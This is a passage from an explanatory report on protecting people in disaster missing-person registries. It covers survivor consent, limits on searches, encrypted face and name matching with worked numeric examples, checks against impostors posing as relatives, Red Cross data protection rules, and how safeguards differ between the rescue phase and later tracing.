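Searchers also don't have to publish everything they collect. The same form advises staff to publish only a photograph and a central phone number, so an extortionist who copies the notice can't call the family. Staff then have to answer the calls. If 40,000 notices each brought one five-minute call, that would take about 3,300 hours, or a week's work for more than 80 people. A website could handle most of this work by passing on written messages without showing either side's number.

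The strongest protection for someone in hiding is to let her answer before the seeker learns anything. If a search matches a woman in a shelter, staff tell her who is looking for her. She can reply, let staff say only that she is safe, or stay silent. Until she decides, the seeker must see the same message as someone whose search matched nobody, because a violent husband who read "we have passed on your message" would learn that she is on the register.

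Asking the found person for permission is easy when a shelter worker can walk across the room. When the person is unconscious, dead or very young, staff have to check the relative's claim and decide on the person's behalf. Waiting for permission also hurts honest seekers, since silence could mean that their sister is dead, unregistered or unwilling to talk. Staff can reduce this harm by asking each person who registers whether they may at least tell relatives that the person is alive.

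### One search at a time

A registry that answers single searches doesn't give strangers the whole list, but they may be able to rebuild it by trying one name after another. Rausch, Chatel and Lueks (2026) warn in *xDup*, a design for comparing aid organisations' lists, that every query reveals something about the other side's records. Only a limit on the number of searches controls this risk.

A daily limit on searches per account would slow an intruder trying to find everyone in a registry. Suppose the registry holds 40,000 people and the intruder has a list of likely names and birth years, one in ten of which matches somebody. Finding everyone would take 400,000 searches, or 11 hours at ten searches a second. With a limit of 20 searches a day per account, the intruder would need 100 false accounts for 200 days. Hospital staff looking for the families of many patients would need a higher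 limit, which the registry could give to accounts it has checked.

Limiting the number of searches does not stop a husband who needs only one to find his wife, so the registry also has to withhold her location until she has answered. A search box doesn't help people who can't spell the name or who would recognise a face only by browsing, but the software can allow for spelling differences, and staff can browse for them.

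Query-only access also gives up a benefit seen in Atami, where publishing names shortened the list of missing people overnight. Officials can get both benefits by publishing a short, checked list of the missing while keeping the register of people in shelters and hospitals closed.

Logging every search takes almost no time, and the Family Links Network's form recommends it. But a log deters police officers from searching out of curiosity only if someone reviews it. Software can flag an account that repeatedly looks up one person or searches without an open case. People listed in the registry can also help detect misuse. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that people may ask when and why staff looked at their data, though not usually for the employees' names.

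### Comparing faces without seeing them

Ordinary encryption protects a stored photograph, but a computer normally has to decrypt the photograph before comparing it with another. Anyone who controls the server at that point can copy it. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

For example, the missing girl's template from the earlier section was (0.6, 0.8), and the hospital photograph's was (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying both by ten gives the whole numbers (6, 8) and (8, 6). Suppose the secret key is 101.

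1. The parents' phone computes the girl's template, (6, 8), and hides each number by adding a random multiple of 101. It sends 6 + 4 × 101 = 410 and 8 + 7 × 101 = 715.
2. The hospital's computer does the same with (8, 6) and sends 8 + 2 × 101 = 210 and 6 + 5 × 101 = 511.
3. The server multiplies and adds as it would with ordinary templates: 410 × 210 + 715 × 511 = 451,465.
4. Whoever holds the key divides the result by 101 and keeps the remainder, which is 96.

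The unencrypted calculation, 6 × 8 + 8 × 6, also gives 96, which corresponds to the earlier score of 0.96. The server did the comparison without access to a readable photograph, template or score. A codebreaker could easily crack this toy version. Real systems use far larger numbers, add small random errors, and give phones a public key that can encrypt numbers but not decrypt them.

How well encryption protects people depends on who holds the secret key. In *CryptoMask* (2023), a trusted party makes the keys, several organisations upload encrypted face templates, a cloud server stores and compares them, and a searcher checks a face against the collection. The server learns neither the face nor the result. If one company made the keys and also ran the server, the encryption would not protect anyone from that company.

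Encryption no longer makes face matching too slow. Choi and Kim's (2024) Blind-Match system compared a face with 6,144 others in 0.74 seconds. If the time grows in proportion to the collection, searching 40,000 faces would take about five seconds, and doing so for 2,000 hospital patients would take about 2.7 hours in total. Blind-Match ranked the right person first in 99.63% of searches on a standard set of face photographs. Accuracy would be lower on pictures from a disaster, because an injured face produces a poor template whether or not it is encrypted.

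In most such systems, a phone or hospital computer must still compute the template from the unprotected photograph. *CryptoFace* (2025) describes a system that does this step under encryption, along with the comparison and the threshold check. The system ran seven times as fast as earlier encrypted networks adapted for faces. Computing the template under encryption would add little privacy in a disaster registry, because the parents' phone already holds the photograph.

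### Impostors who pose as relatives

Encrypting both the photograph and the parents' information matters most when strangers send in pictures of children. Someone who photographs a child begging in the street may suspect an abduction, but the child may be there with her mother. Posting the picture online would then expose a child who isn't missing. Jin, Ge and colleagues designed *Double-Blinded Finder* for this case. It encrypts both, and a public cloud server compares them using a 128-number template plus age and sex. They trained it on 60,000 internet photographs of 6,000 children and described the leakage as negligible, but their summary gives no figures for accuracy or speed.

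*Toward Digitalization* (Ayon and Alam, 2021) identifies the main weakness of the encrypted search, that nobody checks whether the searching "parent" is a relative. A trafficker could submit a picture from a missing-child poster and learn of a match, even though the encryption would hide the photograph from the server.

In Ayon and Alam's system, a seeker gives a national identity number, phone number and other details, and a police station has to approve the report before the software saves the photograph. In a test with invented data, the system rejected a user with a false identity number. But it doesn't use encryption, and after a match it immediately shows the family and the finder each other's details. A violent father with a valid identity card would pass the check. The system also refused a second report of the same person, although two relatives who have lost each other may both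 be looking for that person.

These two designs would work better together. The server would compare encrypted templates and send any match to a case worker, who would check the relative's claim and speak to the child's carers before telling either side about the other.

Encryption also does not limit what people search for. *TargetFinder*, by Khazbak, Qiu and colleagues, proposes searching videos from dashboard cameras and phones while protecting the cameras' owners. It lists both lost children and crime suspects as possible targets.

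### Comparing names on two servers

Most disaster records are text, and organisations can also compare those without showing them to each other. Aid organisations already compare their lists to find people registered with more than one of them. Some exchange hashes, which are scrambled codes computed from a name and birth date. This misses many matches, because "Ernandes" and "Hernández" produce unrelated codes. It also protects people badly, since anyone with the list can compute a particular person's code and check whether it is there.

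In *xDup*, each organisation converts a record into a string of 511 ones and zeros, using a method that gives similar records similar strings. It then splits the string between two servers. If part of the string is 1011, the software picks a random string such as 0110 and works out a second one, 1101, which has a 1 wherever the record's string and the random string differ. One server gets 0110 and the other gets 1101. Each of these looks random, but combining them gives back 1011.

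To compare two records, each server combines its pieces of both into a string of digits. The two strings differ in as many places as the records do, and the servers count these places without showing each other their strings. For each place, one server picks a random number. The other receives that number if the digits match, or one more if they differ, without knowing which it got. The difference between the servers' totals is the count. If the random numbers are 40, 7 and 22 and the other server receives 41, 7 and 23, the totals are 69 and 71, so the strings differ in two places. In the real protocol, the servers never compare these totals openly. A last step tests whether the count is 132 or less, and only the organisation that asked can put the answer together.

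The comparison took three hours at the size Rausch and colleagues designed it for, while an earlier method took about ten days. In a test against 131,072 records, it missed 0.57% of true matches and wrongly flagged 0.098% of new records, or about two in a batch of 2,000. The records were synthetic, with common errors added. A list of unconscious patients without names or birth dates would produce far more missed matches.

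The method suits lists of people who could give their details, such as the Venezuelan volunteer registries. Those sites could have shared who had been marked as found without exchanging phone numbers, and a three-hour wait wouldn't have mattered for entries that went weeks without an update. They would have needed two operators whom everyone trusted not to combine their pieces.

### Who should hold the files?

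Rausch and colleagues suggest the headquarters of two large aid organisations as operators, partly because some such organisations have legal protection against governments. According to the ICRC's *Restoring Family Links and Data Protection* (2019), the ICRC and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies have immunities that can exempt them from national law, but national societies generally don't. When families fear the state, their reports are therefore safer on an ICRC server abroad than at the national society's office. Such a server is also an attractive target for hackers, as the 2022 breach showed, so local staff should send it only the data needed for the search.

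Even when families fear their government, a search generally can't avoid it, because the state usually runs the hospitals and mortuaries. But the government can send lists of patients and bodies to a neutral organisation, which compares them with families' reports without sharing those reports. Rescuers still need to know where to dig, so the organisation can tell them, for example, that eleven people are missing in a building without saying who reported them.

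Under its 2019 biometrics policy, the ICRC gives biometric data to a government only if the transfer serves someone's vital interest and the authority needs the data for a humanitarian duty. An impact assessment must also show that the risks don't outweigh the benefits, and the authority must promise in writing to use the data for nothing else. The person concerned must know about the transfer and not object, except when they are missing and the purpose is to find them. That exception is necessary, but it means people in hiding can't object. After the transfer, the ICRC has only the written promise to rely on.

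Companies that handle the data create a similar problem. The ICRC (2026) tells its delegations to assess the risks before they choose a provider to handle personal data. Under the biometrics policy, the provider must act only on the ICRC's instructions, report any breach at once and consult the ICRC before it answers a government's request for data. A volunteer group could copy these clauses. Running the company's software on the searchers' own computers would be safer still, because the company would never receive a photograph. That requires technical staff, and building the software as well takes years, as it did in the ICRC's face matching project.

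### What the Red Cross rules permit and forbid

The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Code of Conduct on Data Protection* (2015) set common rules for the tracing network. Staff may handle a missing person's data without consent on the other legal grounds described earlier, but they may not reuse it for an incompatible purpose or share it with an organisation that protects it less well. The code has no force of its own within a national society, and the second version, the *RFL Code of Conduct on Data Protection* (2025), still requires each member to write the rules into its own procedures. Compliance with the 2015 code was still low in 2024, although the ICRC says the code was instrumental in organising the response to the 2022 breach.

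The ICRC's biometrics policy allows face recognition for tracing and lets staff compare pictures of the dead with Trace the Face. Before using biometric data, staff must establish that they couldn't achieve the same result without it. They may use DNA to reunite families on a case-by-case basis where the law requires proof of kinship. The ICRC may not make biometric data a condition of its help, so a mother who refuses a face search still gets a search by name. It also may not keep a central biometric database of people who receive aid. If it uses fingerprints to check who has collected food, the data stays on a card the person carries.

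The policy also requires a data protection impact assessment before a new biometric project begins. This is a written review of what could go wrong and what staff will do about it. On the Family Links Network's form, staff list the risks and remedies for each issue, such as hacking or a false claim of kinship, and then record whether the risk is sufficiently reduced, accepted although not fully reduced, or unacceptable. Several of the form's examples concern damage to the organisation's reputation, and this focus could draw attention away from the people in the files.

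There is little public evidence that these assessments change much. The ICRC hasn't published an example of a tracing system that it altered or dropped because of one. The closest case is the review before the 2019 policy, after which the ICRC approved seven uses of biometric data and attached limits to most of them. The ICRC didn't publish a list of earlier uses, so outsiders can't tell what the review stopped.

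### Agreements, forms and drills

Assessments and agreements take days or weeks to write, so they come too late if staff start after an earthquake. The ICRC's policy lets a delegation reuse an assessment from a similar project, so one finished between disasters could cover the next. The network has also written a standard data-sharing agreement for national societies and outside organisations. A hospital and a tracing service could sign it in advance and add terms on who may search the patient list, how many searches they may make and when access ends.

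A shelter's registration form could ask whether relatives may know that the person is there, and whether anyone must not be told. If the two questions together add 20 seconds per person, registering 2,000 people takes about 11 more hours of work, or about half an hour for each of 20 clerks. Staff would then not have to guess who is hiding from whom.

Volunteers rarely have agreements in place, because many start only after the disaster. Someone could build a registry for them beforehand, with closed lists, message passing and logs already switched on. Copying it would take minutes, whereas Bastidas spent an evening building his own.

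By May 2024, 320 Red Cross and Red Crescent staff had received sponsored places on a data protection course run with Maastricht University. There is less public evidence of drills with missing-person data. A useful drill would put 200 invented people on the lists of two hospitals and a shelter, with misspelt names and missing ages, and ask a second team to find them. A third team would pose as relatives and try to collect a child and copy the register. Organisers would count the matches made, the hours taken and the impostors who succeeded. The drill would also test the software, which matters because participants at the 2025 Geneva symposium listed poorly validated models among the risks of using AI in searches, according to the ICRC.

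### Do safeguards cost lives in the first 72 hours?

The most serious objection to safeguards is that people under rubble may die while officials check forms. Delays do happen. Police waited nearly four days for a phone company to release the location of Kelsey Smith's phone, and the Australian Red Cross had to rebuild lists that the foreign ministry already held but did not share.

Most of the safeguards above restrict what seekers and the public learn, so they don't slow rescuers' digging. Logging is automatic, and encrypted searches take seconds or hours. Checking whether a man is really a child's uncle happens after rescuers have found the child.

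Some safeguards would stop a search if organisers applied them at the wrong stage. By midday on the day after the Venezuelan earthquakes, one registry held 38,652 reports. Ayon and Alam's design would require police to approve each one, which would have taken about 3,200 hours at five minutes per report. At the same rate, checking only the 2,605 people users had marked as located would have taken about 217 hours. A registry should therefore accept reports from anyone and check the seeker only after a match.

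Rules can also differ between rescue and later tracing. *Basic Principles of Data Protection*, a chapter of a handbook for humanitarian organisations, says staff need not explain the data collection to everyone beforehand if doing so would seriously delay aid. If the ICRC must take over another organisation's biometric system so that people keep receiving aid, its policy lets it start at once and finish the impact assessment within six months. *Application of data protection laws with a proposal for a flexible regime* goes further, proposing separate data protection rules for humanitarian crises. The division below is a similar proposal.

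| Decision | During rescue | During later tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a phone's position | Operator gives it to rescuers without consent | Searchers justify each request |
| Accepting a missing report | From anyone, unchecked | From anyone, with a check after a match |
| Explaining how searchers use the data | Posters and radio | Individual explanation |
| Comparing lists between organisations | Directly, if no protected system is ready | Encrypted |
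| Assessing the risks | Reuse an earlier assessment | Complete a new one |
| Giving out a survivor's address | Only if the survivor agrees | Only if the survivor agrees |
| Releasing a child | Only after a check | Only after a check |

The rules in the last two rows stay the same because neither an address nor custody of a child helps crews dig people out. In the other rows, organisers may keep the looser rules because they are convenient. To prevent this, they could set an end date on the first day, such as two weeks after the disaster, and require a written reason to extend it. In Venezuela that date would have been 8 July, when crews were already recovering bodies.
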